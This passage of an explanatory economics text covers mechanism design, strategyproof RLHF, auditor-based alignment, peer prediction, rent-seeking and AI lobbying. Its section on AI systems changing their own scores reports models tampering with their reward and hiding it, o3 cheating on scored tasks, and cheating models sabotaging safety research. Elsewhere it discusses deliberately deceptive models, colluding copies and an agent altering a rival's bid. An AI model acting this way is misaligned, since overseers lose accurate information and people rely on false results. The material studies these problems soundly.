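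A more cautious rule is to condemn only changes that leave a person worse off by both the old ranking and the new one. Ben's advertisement would be condemned under this rule, since it left Ana with three fewer apples and no more bread. But suppose she were one customer among thousands and the advertisement changed only her tastes, so that a loaf still traded for one apple. She would end up with two apples and eight loaves, which is worse than five of each by her old ranking and better by her new one, so this rule would not be enough to judge the advertisement.

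## Designing rules under which self-interest gives good results

Many of the remedies discussed so far require a government to know things that only the people involved know, such as how much a household would pay to avoid a flood. Asking them doesn't help if they gain by lying. In mechanism design, a branch of economics, researchers look for rules under which people don't gain by lying. They start with the outcome somebody wants and work out which rules would lead self-interested people to it, whereas the usual approach is to take the rules as given and work out where self-interest leads.

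A mechanism is a set of rules that turns participants' reports or actions into outcomes and payments. It is incentive compatible if honest reporting is each participant's best choice. Leonid Hurwicz introduced the first idea in 1960 and the second in 1972, according to *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' explanation of the Nobel prize he shared with Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson.

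### An auction in which honesty pays

Suppose a sack of cocoa is worth $10 to Ana and $7 to Ben, and the seller knows neither figure. The seller holds a second-price auction, which William Vickrey analysed in 1961. Ana and Ben each submit a sealed bid, and the higher bidder gets the sack but pays the lower bid. If both bid what the sack is worth to them, Ana wins, pays $7 and gains $3.

Neither Ana nor Ben can do better by lying. Ana gets the sack for $7 with any bid above $7 and loses it with any bid below that. Ben can win only by bidding more than $10, and he would then pay $10 for a sack worth $7 to him. Lying doesn't help whatever the other person bids, because each person's bid affects whether they win but not what they pay if they do. Ana's best bid is therefore $10, which wins exactly when the price is below $10.

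If the winner paid their own bid, Ana would have to guess how far below $10 she could bid and still win. If she expected Ben to bid $5 and offered $6, Ben could win with $6.50, even though he values the sack less than she does.

### The revelation principle

By the revelation principle, any result that people reach in the equilibrium of some mechanism is also the result of an incentive compatible mechanism that just asks them what they know. A designer therefore can't achieve more with an ingenious game than with a mechanism that asks people for the truth and gives them reason to tell it.

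For example, when two bidders have values spread evenly between zero and some maximum, and the winner pays their own bid, in one equilibrium each bids half of what the item is worth to them. The designer could instead ask for their values and have a program bid half on their behalf. If a bidder could profit by lying to the program, they could also have profited by bidding something other than half in the original auction, which the equilibrium rules out. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, remark that such a person would have had a reason "to lie to himself".

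The revelation principle implies that a designer needs to search only among mechanisms that reward honesty. If none of them achieves a goal, no other rules will. The principle doesn't guarantee that people will reach the good equilibrium, since a mechanism may also have bad ones.

### Charging people for their effect on others

Until about 1970, economists generally believed that nobody could finance flood defences and other shared goods efficiently, because each person would understate their value and leave the others to pay. Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves then found payments that solve this problem. These payments and Vickrey's auction together make up the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism.

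Suppose a flood barrier costs $100 and is worth $50, $40 and $30 to three households. The village builds it if the values the households report add up to more than the cost, and each household then pays the cost minus what the other two reported. Honest reports total $120, so the village builds the barrier, and the households pay $30, $20 and $10.

The first household gains $50 − $30 = $20, the same as the whole village's gain of $120 − $100. The payment rule makes each household's gain from the barrier equal to the village's, so each wants it built exactly when it is worth building. If the first household claimed a value of $29, the total would fall to $99, the barrier would not be built, and the household would lose its $20 gain. If the barrier were really worth only $25 to the household, exaggerating could get it built, but the household would pay $30 and lose $5.

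In general, VCG charges each participant for the loss that their presence causes everyone else. In the auction, Ana pays $7 because without her Ben would have had the sack, which is worth $7 to him. The charge resembles a Pigouvian tax, except that the designer learns the size of the harm from the participants. With the five chocolate makers and two sacks, each winner would pay $8, the lowest price at which that market balanced.

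### Who pays for the honesty

The three households pay a total of $60 for a barrier that costs $100, so somebody else has to supply the other $40. This shortfall arises because each household receives the barrier's full surplus of $20, which adds up to $60 when the barrier creates only $20.

The village could add to each household's bill a charge that doesn't depend on that household's report. Households would still have no reason to lie, but the village may collect more than the cost. Refunding the excess would give them a new reason to lie, because their reports would affect their refunds, and throwing it away would be wasteful. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed that, in general, no choice of charges balances the budget for every set of values the households might have.

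The budget can balance if honesty only has to be each household's best choice on average, when the others are honest too. But some households would then prefer not to take part, so the village has to make participation compulsory. If participation is voluntary and the decision must be unanimous, the chance of funding a project can shrink towards zero as the number of people grows, even when everyone knows they could all gain. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences suggests this may be why English villages drained marshes and enclosed fields much earlier than French villages, which required unanimity.

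### Voting without payments

VCG works only if people can pay or be paid, and if the value they place on the barrier doesn't depend on how rich they are. Without payments, rules that rely on self-interest can achieve much less.

Suppose three people use the Borda count to choose among four answers, W, X, Y and Z. Each person's ranking gives the answers 3, 2, 1 and 0 points in order. Two people rank them W, X, Y, Z, and the third prefers X, W, Y, Z. W wins with 8 points to X's 7. But if the third person dishonestly ranks W last, W gets only 6 points and X wins.

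Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that nearly every voting rule can reward dishonest voting. Suppose at least three outcomes can win, voters may rank them in any order, and the rule doesn't use chance. Then honesty is always best for every voter only under a dictatorship, where one particular person's favourite always wins. Majority voting between two outcomes avoids the problem, because a voter can only help their favourite or hurt it. With three or more, a voter can also gain by ranking a strong rival dishonestly, and there is no charge to discourage this.

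There are exceptions when preferences have a simple structure. Suppose three people sharing an office want it at 18, 20 and 25 degrees, and each is less happy the further the temperature is from their ideal. If the thermostat is set to the average request, the third person can claim to want 37 degrees and get 25. If it is set to the middle request, the temperature is 20 and exaggerating changes nothing.

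### Why some good trades never happen

Hurwicz had already proved that in an exchange economy like Ana and Ben's, no incentive compatible mechanism that people join voluntarily always reaches an efficient allocation. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that the problem persists even in a single sale where honesty only has to be best on average.

Suppose an owner and a buyer each value an object at some amount between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Each knows only their own value. Trading whenever the buyer values the object more would produce an average gain of 1/6.

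Under VCG payments, the buyer would pay what the object is worth to the seller, and the seller would receive what it is worth to the buyer. If it is worth 0.5 to the seller and 0.8 to the buyer, the buyer pays 0.5, the seller receives 0.8, and an outsider has to add 0.3, which is the entire gain from the trade. The average subsidy therefore equals the average gain, 1/6. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no mechanism can achieve every worthwhile trade with a smaller average subsidy if both sides join willingly.

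Without a subsidy, the best rule allows a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. The average gain is then 9/64, about 84 percent of the 1/6 that would result if every worthwhile trade happened. The rule misses 44 percent of worthwhile trades, but these are the ones with the smallest gains.

A simple bargaining game achieves this maximum. Both sides name a price, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. In one equilibrium, a seller with a value of 0.5 asks for 0.58, while a buyer with a value of 0.6 offers only 0.48, so they miss a trade worth 0.1. A fixed price of 0.5, which either side could refuse, would capture 75 percent of the possible gain.

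This result limits how much AI agents could achieve by making negotiation easier. The cocoa grower and the village might fail to agree even if negotiating took no time or effort, because each has a reason to misrepresent what the forest is worth to them. The theorem doesn't apply if both already know that a trade is worthwhile. Gresik and Satterthwaite (1989), in *The Rate at Which a Simple Market Converges to Efficiency*, also found that some trading mechanisms lose less efficiency as the number of traders grows.

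### Collusion and false identities

Incentive compatibility protects a mechanism against people who lie separately, but not against people who coordinate their lies. If Ben agrees to bid nothing in the second-price auction, Ana gets the sack free and can share the $7 she saves with him. Ben can't profit by breaking the agreement, because Ana still bids $10. The payment rule for the barrier is even more vulnerable to collusion. If the first two households each claimed that the barrier was worth $1,000 to them, the rule would pay them $930 each.

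One person pretending to be several can do similar damage. Suppose the seller has two sacks, and Ana and Ben each need both to fill an order. The pair is worth $10 to Ana and $7 to Ben, so under VCG Ana should win and pay $7. But Ben registers as two bidders, each of whom offers $11 for a single sack. Both win, because their bids total $22. Neither pays anything, because VCG charges each winner only for the loss its presence causes the other bidders, and if either were removed, the other's $11 bid would still beat Ana's $10.

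An AI system that can copy itself or open accounts can easily create false identities. A mechanism open to such systems needs a reliable way to tell which participants are separate, as a policy of equal ownership would.

### What changes when the participants are AI systems

Economists have to take people's objectives as given, whereas AI developers can shape a system's objective through training or instructions. In Erlei and Meub's market, one sentence about fairness made the AI experts nearly honest. But developers can't be certain what objective a system has, so they may design rules for one it doesn't have.

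Payments also have to count in the system's objective. The second-price auction works because Ana would rather keep her money. An agent whose objective counted only cocoa would bid any amount, just as the agent that counted only loaves sold all of Ana's apples. A fine can deter such an agent's owner, but it deters the agent only if it affects something in the agent's objective.

The designer's list of possible actions may be incomplete too. The proof that honesty is best in the auction covers only the choice of bid. Ana's agent would gain nothing by reading Ben's sealed bid, but it would save her $6 by changing that bid to $1. Participants may also try to influence whoever sets the rules.

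*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) raises the further objection that VCG assumes each participant has one true valuation, but a language model's preferences can change with its prompt. The paper proves that, for any VCG payment scheme, some assignment of prompts makes lying more profitable than honesty. This is a serious problem if the valuation is supposed to be the model's own. When the model acts for a person, the person's valuation is what counts, and the practical question is whether the model reports it faithfully.

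### Matching mechanisms with AI agents

*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tested this in markets without money. Five agents applied to five others, as job seekers to companies, students to high schools or parents to nurseries. The researchers gave each agent a ranking of the other side and let every agent see all the rankings, which made it as easy as possible to lie profitably. The agents ran on GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. In some markets they negotiated freely, and in others each applicant submitted a ranking to a mechanism.

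The best-known of these mechanisms is deferred acceptance. Applicants apply to their first choice, and each company provisionally keeps the applicant it likes best and rejects the others, who apply to their next choice. A company can drop its applicant if one it prefers applies later. Applicants lose nothing by trying a long shot first, so applying in their true order of preference is always best for them. The older Boston mechanism makes every acceptance final immediately, so an applicant rejected by their first choice may find that their second choice is already full.

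Most of the theory's predictions about outcomes held. A match is stable if no applicant and company would both rather have each other than the partners they got. Deferred acceptance produced a stable match at least 86 percent of the time in every setting, compared with at most 60 percent when agents negotiated in randomly assigned pairs. Agents who could choose whom to talk to did better than those in random pairs, and in a few settings they did as well as deferred acceptance. Under the Boston mechanism, many agents lied about their preferences and usually gained by it.

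The table compares honesty with earlier experiments on people.

| Mechanism | Is honesty always best for applicants? | Honest AI agents | Honest people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | 95% | About 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | No | 87% | About 70% |
| Applicants choose in random order | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |

The adjusted version of deferred acceptance cancels some companies' priorities when this gives applicants better matches. The researchers had predicted that AI agents would exploit it and be less honest than people, but they were more honest, and when they did lie it often backfired. (The comparison in the last row is rougher, because the people received different instructions.)

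Another prediction failed for top trading cycles, in which applicants in effect swap their priorities at different companies. Honesty is always an applicant's best strategy under this mechanism, but Gemini agents were less honest under it than under the adjusted mechanism, where lying can help an applicant. GPT agents were more honest under top trading cycles. Agents were also slightly less honest as job seekers than as students or parents, although the problems were otherwise identical.

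The agents sometimes named the mechanism or its best strategy, though their instructions had mentioned neither. They may have recalled a textbook result instead of working it out, so they might not be as honest under a new mechanism.

### Honest feedback from people

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) also relies on people's reports. Labelers compare pairs of answers, and training makes a model more likely to give the kind they prefer. A labeler who wants to steer the model may have a reason to lie. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) explains that when RLHF combines differing preferences, it can act like a Borda count, the points system that rewarded the dishonest voter.

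*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that under one existing method a single strategic labeler can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. In the paper's example, the labeler disagrees with everyone else and gains influence by pretending to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody.

They also prove that, with *k* labelers, any training method that prevents such lies by making honesty best for every labeler can achieve as little as 1/*k* of the best total welfare. The proof turns the training method into a voting rule. A rule that keeps everyone honest must either always follow the same labeler or always choose between the same two answers, and both can be terrible for the rest of the labelers.

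Kleine Buening and colleagues' remedy estimates each labeler's preferences separately and, as with the office thermostat, takes the median for each feature of an answer. Labelers gain less from lying as they make more comparisons, and the result approaches the best one as there are more labelers and comparisons. The guarantee requires that the model can adjust each feature independently, but longer answers, for instance, are usually also more detailed. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) uses payments instead, which Kleine Buening and colleagues consider often impractical.

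A newer result is more favorable to ordinary RLHF. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) show that RLHF has the same effect on people's welfare as picking a labeler at random for each question and following their choice. If labelers always choose the answer they prefer, nobody can gain by lying. The result assumes that people's preferences are weighted sums of known features and that the training questions resemble those the model will face in use.

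The two papers are compatible if we account for noisy choices. A labeler who slightly prefers an answer might choose it only 60 percent of the time, so they gain influence by choosing it every time. A labeler who already chooses their preferred answer every time has no room to exaggerate.

Following a random labeler can also be very wasteful, because it ignores how much people care. Suppose nine people each gain 1 from answer X, and one person gains 100 from answer Y. Always giving Y would produce a total gain of 100, but following a random labeler produces about 18 on average, which is less than a coin flip between X and Y would. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss has no limit. The loss was moderate in the four sets of real choices they studied, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, because minorities with such strong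 preferences were rare.

They also show how to guarantee everyone a minimum level of welfare by raising the welfare weights of the people who would otherwise fall below it. With the chatbot answers, this protected the few people who would have been harmed most, but it lowered average welfare.

### Alignment as equilibrium design

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, propose treating alignment as a problem of choosing rules with a good equilibrium. They start from Gary Becker's 1968 theory of crime, in which an offender weighs the gain from an offence against the likelihood and severity of punishment. In their version, an AI solver answers questions and an AI auditor decides whether to check the answers. An incentive here is a training signal that makes some behaviour more likely, so a penalty can work during training even if the model has no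 aversion to it.

Suppose the solver gains 2 from giving a bad answer and loses 10 if caught. The auditor gains 5 for catching a bad answer, loses 1 for every check, and loses another 3 if the checked answer was good. In equilibrium, the auditor checks 20 percent of answers, which makes the solver indifferent between giving good and bad ones. The solver gives bad answers half the time, which makes the auditor indifferent about checking.

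Doubling the solver's penalty to 20 makes the auditor check half as often, and half of the answers are still bad. Raising the auditor's reward for a catch from 5 to 13 reduces the share of bad answers to a quarter. This happens because each side keeps the other indifferent, so the solver's penalty determines how often the auditor checks, while the share of bad answers depends on the auditor's rewards.

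This equilibrium is not stable. When answers improve, the auditor has less reason to check them, and when it checks less, the answers get worse again. Agarwal and colleagues therefore adjusted the rewards during training. Their solver wrote code or declined to answer, and their auditor wrote tests meant to expose mistakes. After each round of training, a controller chose among eight sets of rewards, favouring those that had produced good results.

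The share of problems for which the solver submitted wrong code fell from 62 to 29 percent, whereas it stayed at about 60 percent under fixed rewards. On a different set of problems, the solver's share was 57 percent, compared with 84 percent for a model trained with a fixed reward for correctness. But the solver achieved this partly by declining more often. It solved fewer of these problems than the fixed-reward model, and it scored worse than even the untrained model on the researchers' own measure of value. Each method had only one training run, so luck may explain part of the difference.

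Code is an easy case because tests show whether it works. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses peer prediction for questions whose answers nobody can check. This method scores one model's answer by how much it helps a third model, the expert, predict a second model's answer. If seeing the first answer raises the expert's probability for the second from 20 to 60 percent, the score is log 3. An answer that leaves the probability unchanged scores zero. If the models start with the same expectations, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium has a higher expected score.

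The expert can be surprisingly weak. Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to deceive, then restored most of its lost accuracy using peer prediction with an expert about sixty times smaller. In a separate test, models that judged answers directly did worse than chance at detecting deception by models 5 to 20 times their size.

The score rewards a model for reporting what it believes, even if the belief is false, so a mistake that all the models share can score well. The guarantee also covers only a model that deceives alone, and Qiu and colleagues leave collusion as an open problem. Copies of one model might tell the same lie without communicating, and each copy's answer would then help the expert predict the others'.

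## When competitors rewrite the rules

The welfare theorems and designed mechanisms both assume that participants can't change the rules. In the second-price auction, Ana pays $7 for a sack of cocoa worth $10 to her, and Ben gets nothing. If an official could bar either of them from bidding, the other would get the sack free and be $7 better off. Each therefore has a reason to spend up to $7 to win over the official. Economists call this rent-seeking, which means spending resources to win a privilege or transfer without producing anything.

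### The cost of winning a privilege

By the 1960s, economists had estimated that monopolies do very little harm by keeping output too low. Tullock (2003), in *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept*, recalls two estimates for the United States, of 0.07 and 0.01 percent of national output. In 1967 he argued that these estimates left out a cost. A firm that can gain a monopoly profit of $100 by spending $99 on keeping its rivals out will do so. It ends up only $1 ahead, and the $99 has gone on something that no customer values. Tullock compared this to theft, in which a stolen radio only changes hands, but the burglar's time and the money people spend on locks are lost.

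Krueger's *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974) gave rent-seeking its name and described how firms competed for import licences. Some governments issued licences in proportion to the size of a firm's factories, so a firm with idle machines might still expand its factories. Others divided the licences among all applicants, which attracted too many small firms. Where officials decided case by case, firms moved to the capital, paid bribes or hired the officials' relatives. Krueger pointed out that bribes do more than transfer money to officials, because they also lead people to compete for the officials' jobs, for instance by studying longer or staying unemployed until a post opens.

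Krueger estimated that such privileges were worth 7.3 percent of India's national income in 1964, and that import licences made up about 70 percent of the total. In Turkey, import licences alone were worth about 15 percent of national output in 1968. These figures measure the value of the privileges, not what people wasted competing for them. Mohammad and Whalley (1984), in *Rent Seeking in India*, put the waste at 30 to 45 percent of India's output in 1980–81, but only by assuming that people spend as much on winning a privilege as it is worth.

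### The Tullock contest

Tullock's 1980 model of a contest, which Hillman and Ursprung (2016), in *Where are the Rent Seekers?*, set out in an appendix, shows when that assumption is reasonable. Several firms compete for a prize worth *V*, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. A firm that spends *x* while the others spend *R* can expect to gain

*V* × *x*/(*x* + *R*) − *x*.

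The firm should keep spending until another dollar adds only a dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when *V* × *R*/(*x* + *R*)² = 1. If *n* equal firms all spend the same amount, *R* is (*n* − 1)*x*, and each firm spends *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*². Together they spend (*n* − 1)/*n* of the prize's value. The table shows the results for a licence worth $100.

| Rivals | Each spends | Total spent | Each expects to gain |
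|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $25.00 | $50 | $25.00 |
| 4 | $18.75 | $75 | $6.25 |
| 10 | $9.00 | $90 | $1.00 |

More competition therefore means more waste, the reverse of what happens when firms compete on price. Going from two rivals to nine raises the waste in Tullock's contest from 50 to 89 percent of the prize, whereas the same change in Cournot's market cut the lost surplus from 11 percent to 1 percent. A seller's price cut benefits customers, but a firm's extra spending on persuading an official mostly cancels out its rivals' spending. If two rivals both halved their spending, each would save $12.50 and have the same chance of winning.

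This waste comes on top of the harm the monopoly does later. Cournot's monopolist destroyed $800 of a possible $3,200 surplus and kept $1,600 as profit. If ten firms had first competed for the monopoly in a Tullock contest, they would have spent $1,440 between them, which would have raised the total loss from 25 percent of the possible surplus to 70 percent.

### Capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates. In 1971 George Stigler argued that this is the normal result of regulation, because an industry can use the state to keep out competitors and hold up prices. He pointed out that the American airline regulator, created in 1938, had never let a new major airline start.

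Mancur Olson had already explained in 1965 why customers often fail to prevent this. Suppose ten growers would each gain $1 million from a ban on imports, and ten million shoppers would each lose $2. The ban would do $10 million more harm than good. But defeating it is worth only $2 to each shopper, who would rather let others pay for the campaign against it. Hillman and Ursprung give a formula for contests in which people decide separately how much to contribute to their own side. By this formula, the growers' chance of winning is one grower's stake divided by the sum of one grower's stake and one shopper's, or 1,000,000/1,000,002. The growers are almost certain to win, and the two sides together spend only about $2.

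Tullock was puzzled that there seemed to be less rent-seeking than his theory predicted, and he accepted this kind of free-riding as part of the explanation. But a little lobbying can accompany a lot of harm, as in this example, where the growers spend so little because hardly anybody opposes them.

Even a government that wants to protect the public may fail if the industry knows more than it does. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole analysed this problem in 1991. Suppose only one firm can build a flood barrier, at a cost of either $60 million or $100 million, and only the firm knows which. The government has to offer $100 million to be sure of getting the barrier, so a low-cost firm would make a $40 million profit. To avoid overpaying, the government sets up an agency that can sometimes find proof that the cost is low. A low-cost firm would pay the agency's officials up to $40 million,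 perhaps as well-paid jobs later, to report that they found nothing.

The government can prevent this by rewarding the officials for finding proof, but the reward has to match whatever the firm could offer them. It can also make the secret less valuable by agreeing to reimburse the firm's actual costs, but the firm would then have little reason to keep them down. If everyone could see what the barrier would cost, the officials would have no secret to keep in exchange for the firm's offer.

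### Becker's reply

Gary Becker argued in 1983 that competition between pressure groups limits how wasteful government transfers can be. Suppose farmers want a subsidy worth $100 to them. The tax that pays for it costs taxpayers more than $100 because it also discourages some work, and they will resist much harder if it costs them $200 than if it costs them $110. The most wasteful policies should therefore meet the most opposition, and the policies that survive should be fairly efficient ways of moving money from one group to another.

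Hillman and Ursprung object that this conclusion leaves out what the groups spend fighting each other, which Becker acknowledged was a cost. They also cite Toke Aidt's finding that the argument works only if every group is organized and active. In the import ban example, doubling each shopper's loss from $2 to $4 would still leave the growers with a more than 99.999 percent chance of winning.

Tullock thought voters could even make transfers more wasteful. Openly raising bus drivers' pay might anger taxpayers, so a government runs nearly empty buses instead, which increases the demand for drivers. The drivers gain less than they would from a pay rise costing the same, but few taxpayers notice.

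Events give both sides some support. In 1978 the US Congress deregulated the airlines over the objections of most of the large ones. Becker's theory would suggest this outcome for a costly policy, but by then the restrictions had lasted forty years. Good measurements of rent-seeking are scarce, partly because governments that hand out privileges have little reason to collect the data. Some researchers have resorted to counting lawyers, golf courses and expensive restaurants in capital cities, according to Hillman and Ursprung, who conclude that rent-seeking is worse in autocracies, where rulers can openly reward individuals.

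*Preventing Regulatory Capture*, a 2013 book edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, warns against assuming capture whenever an industry likes a rule. To establish capture, one has to show that the industry sought the policy, that its efforts brought the policy about, and that the policy harms the public. This is a sensible standard for AI companies, which have recently spent heavily on politics.

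### AI companies and AI law

Two networks of super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums, competed over AI policy in the 2026 American elections. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its main donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million, and that Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on the condition that none of the money go toward elections.

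Leading the Future said it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, including money for nonprofit groups, according to NOTUS. Its election filings show $50.8 million raised for the year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI developers and investors had given more than $180 million to political groups linked to the industry by September 2026. Direct lobbying cost far less. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI spent $2.22 million lobbying the federal government and Anthropic spent $3.53 million, both well above the year before, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*.

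The money had little visible effect on the elections. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 seats. The most expensive race was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to a candidate who also campaigned on AI safety. As in a Tullock contest, much of each side's spending probably offset the other's.

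Voters influenced AI policy directly when the issue was local, rejecting AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on election day. But a clause in a federal bill is much harder to notice than a data centre, so a company that loses elections may still influence the law. Leading the Future spent most of its general-election money on safe seats, where it could hardly change the result but might earn the goodwill of future legislators.

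The sums alone don't show how much of this was rent-seeking; one also has to look at the rules a company asks for. Molly White, an independent researcher, says in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that the political fight mirrors the commercial rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic. But a campaign could be worth far more than it costs if it supports a law that prevents a catastrophe or opposes one that blocks useful products for no benefit.

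### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes its main terms. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could seek to suspend a model, and it would have to persuade a federal court. Outside evaluators would check the models, and the bill would override some state laws.

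Critics thought these terms suited the developers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that the court would have to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer and users. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. The evaluators would need no licence, and the companies they evaluated could pay them. The payment couldn't depend on the result, but a company could choose a more lenient evaluator next time. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available". Hashim does credit the draft with covering company security and AI systems that escape control better than the main bill already before Congress.

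*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, who said the company's draft bill translated its published proposals into legal language for a few congressional offices. Cimino argued that the power to halt a model needs protection against abuse, but agreed that the bar must not be so high that nobody uses it. He said the damage thresholds came from California law and might need another look, and he promised to revise the wording on state laws. Mowshowitz thinks the government must be able to block a model first and argue about it later, because some AI disasters would be irreversible.

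In December Amodei said that he had not read the text and that his team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). He also said that Anthropic had pressed in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts for laws stronger than California's, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026).

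The episode doesn't meet the standard for capture, because the draft never became law, but it does show how capture could happen. Legislators turned to a company that knows the technology better than they do, and its draft limited what a regulator could do to the company. Anthropic's support for stricter state laws counts against a purely selfish explanation, although a company may also favour rules that burden its rivals more than itself. The episode fits Becker's theory fairly well, since opponents won a promise of changes within days. But they could object only because somebody had leaked the text.

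AI companies might later gain influence that doesn't depend on lobbying. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes a future in which a few companies control systems that most of the economy needs, and could pressure a country by cutting off its access. Carvalho presents this as an extreme case, and it could happen only if competitors can't catch up cheaply.

### AI systems that change their own scores

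An AI system can also interfere with the test or reward people use to judge it, which is different from exploiting an incomplete reward. The teacher who spent all ten hours on test preparation neglected problem-solving, but her pupils still learned something. If she could alter their marks, she could earn the full bonus without teaching, and the value to her pupils would fall from 3.16 to zero.

Researchers have seen AI systems do this. In 2024 Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model that had learned milder forms of gaming during training altered its own reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, and tried to hide the change in seven of those. In 2025 the evaluation group METR found that OpenAI's o3 model cheated in about 30 percent of attempts at one set of research tasks, but in less than 1 percent of attempts at a broader set. METR suspected that the rates differed because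 the model could see how the research tasks were scored.

Such behaviour resembles rent-seeking because the system works on the rule instead of the task. But a firm that wins a monopoly takes money from its customers, while a high score by itself transfers nothing. The waste in Tullock's contest is what the rivals spend, and a system that alters its own score may have no rivals and use almost no resources. The harm comes from the undone work and from people relying on a false result. The system is more like a firm that pays an agency to conceal the firm's low costs, since in both cases the people in charge lose information they need.

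The motive may differ too. A firm lobbies because it expects to gain, but an AI system may alter a score merely because training has reinforced similar actions. In another Anthropic study, from November 2025, models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to misbehave in unrelated ways, including sabotaging safety research. When the researchers told the models during training that cheating was acceptable in those tasks, the models still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. Telling a firm that lobbying is acceptable wouldn't change what it gains from a monopoly.

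Tampering with scores would be rent-seeking in the full sense if AI systems competed for something valuable that depended on those scores. Suppose ten agents compete for a contract worth $100 to their owners, and each can pay for computing time to inflate its score. If each agent's chance of winning equals its share of this spending, they will spend a total of $90 inflating their scores.

Designers can make such tampering harder by running the test on a computer that the agents can't reach. A democracy can't protect its laws from companies in the same way, because the people and companies subject to a law are entitled to argue for changing it.

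## Whether meeting some of the conditions is enough

No real market meets every condition of the first welfare theorem. In 1956 Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved that meeting one more condition can make things worse while others remain unmet. Economists call their result the theory of the second best.

Gradoz (2025), in *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best*, explains the idea with a chocolate cake. A cook who has no chocolate would do better to choose another recipe or buy a cake than to follow the rest of the original recipe.

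### A polluting monopoly

In the market from Cournot's model, a unit costs $20 to produce and customers buy *Q* units when the price is 100 − *Q* dollars. If each unit also does $40 of harm to people nearby, it is worth making only if a customer values it at $60 or more, which is true of the first 40 units. Customers value these at $80 on average, so the net gain is an average of $20 per unit, or $800 in total.

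If a monopolist ignores the pollution, it charges $60 and sells 40 units. This output is the best possible even though two of the theorem's conditions fail, because the monopolist's markup happens to equal the harm from the pollution.

If the monopoly is broken up into many competing firms that take the price as given, the price falls to $20 and customers buy 80 units. The extra 40 units do as much net harm as the first 40 do net good, so the 80 units together produce no net gain.

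The government could instead keep the monopoly and impose a Pigouvian tax of $40 a unit. Under competition, this tax would bring the price to $60 and restore the $800 net gain. But the monopolist responds by charging $80 and selling only 20 units, which reduces the net gain to $600.

The table adds markets with a few firms that choose their output as Cournot assumed.

| Firms | Net gain without a tax | Net gain with a $40 tax | Best tax per unit |
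|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $800 | $600 | $0 |
| 2 | $711 | $711 | $20 |
| 4 | $512 | $768 | $30 |
| 9 | $288 | $792 | $36 |
| Very many | $0 | $800 | $40 |

The full tax does damage with one firm, makes no difference with two, and achieves 96 percent of the possible gain with four.

The lecture notes *Non competitive output markets* derive the best tax on a polluting monopolist. It equals the harm from one more unit, minus the revenue the monopolist loses on its other sales by cutting the price to sell it. At 40 units both amounts are $40, so the best tax is zero. If each unit did only $20 of harm, the best output would be 60 units, and the government would have to pay the polluter $40 a unit to produce that much.

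### Why one failure changes the other rules

In this example, the efficient price is $60. Either a tax or a markup can raise the price to $60, but the two together raise it too far. A tax equal to the harm is right only if there is no markup.

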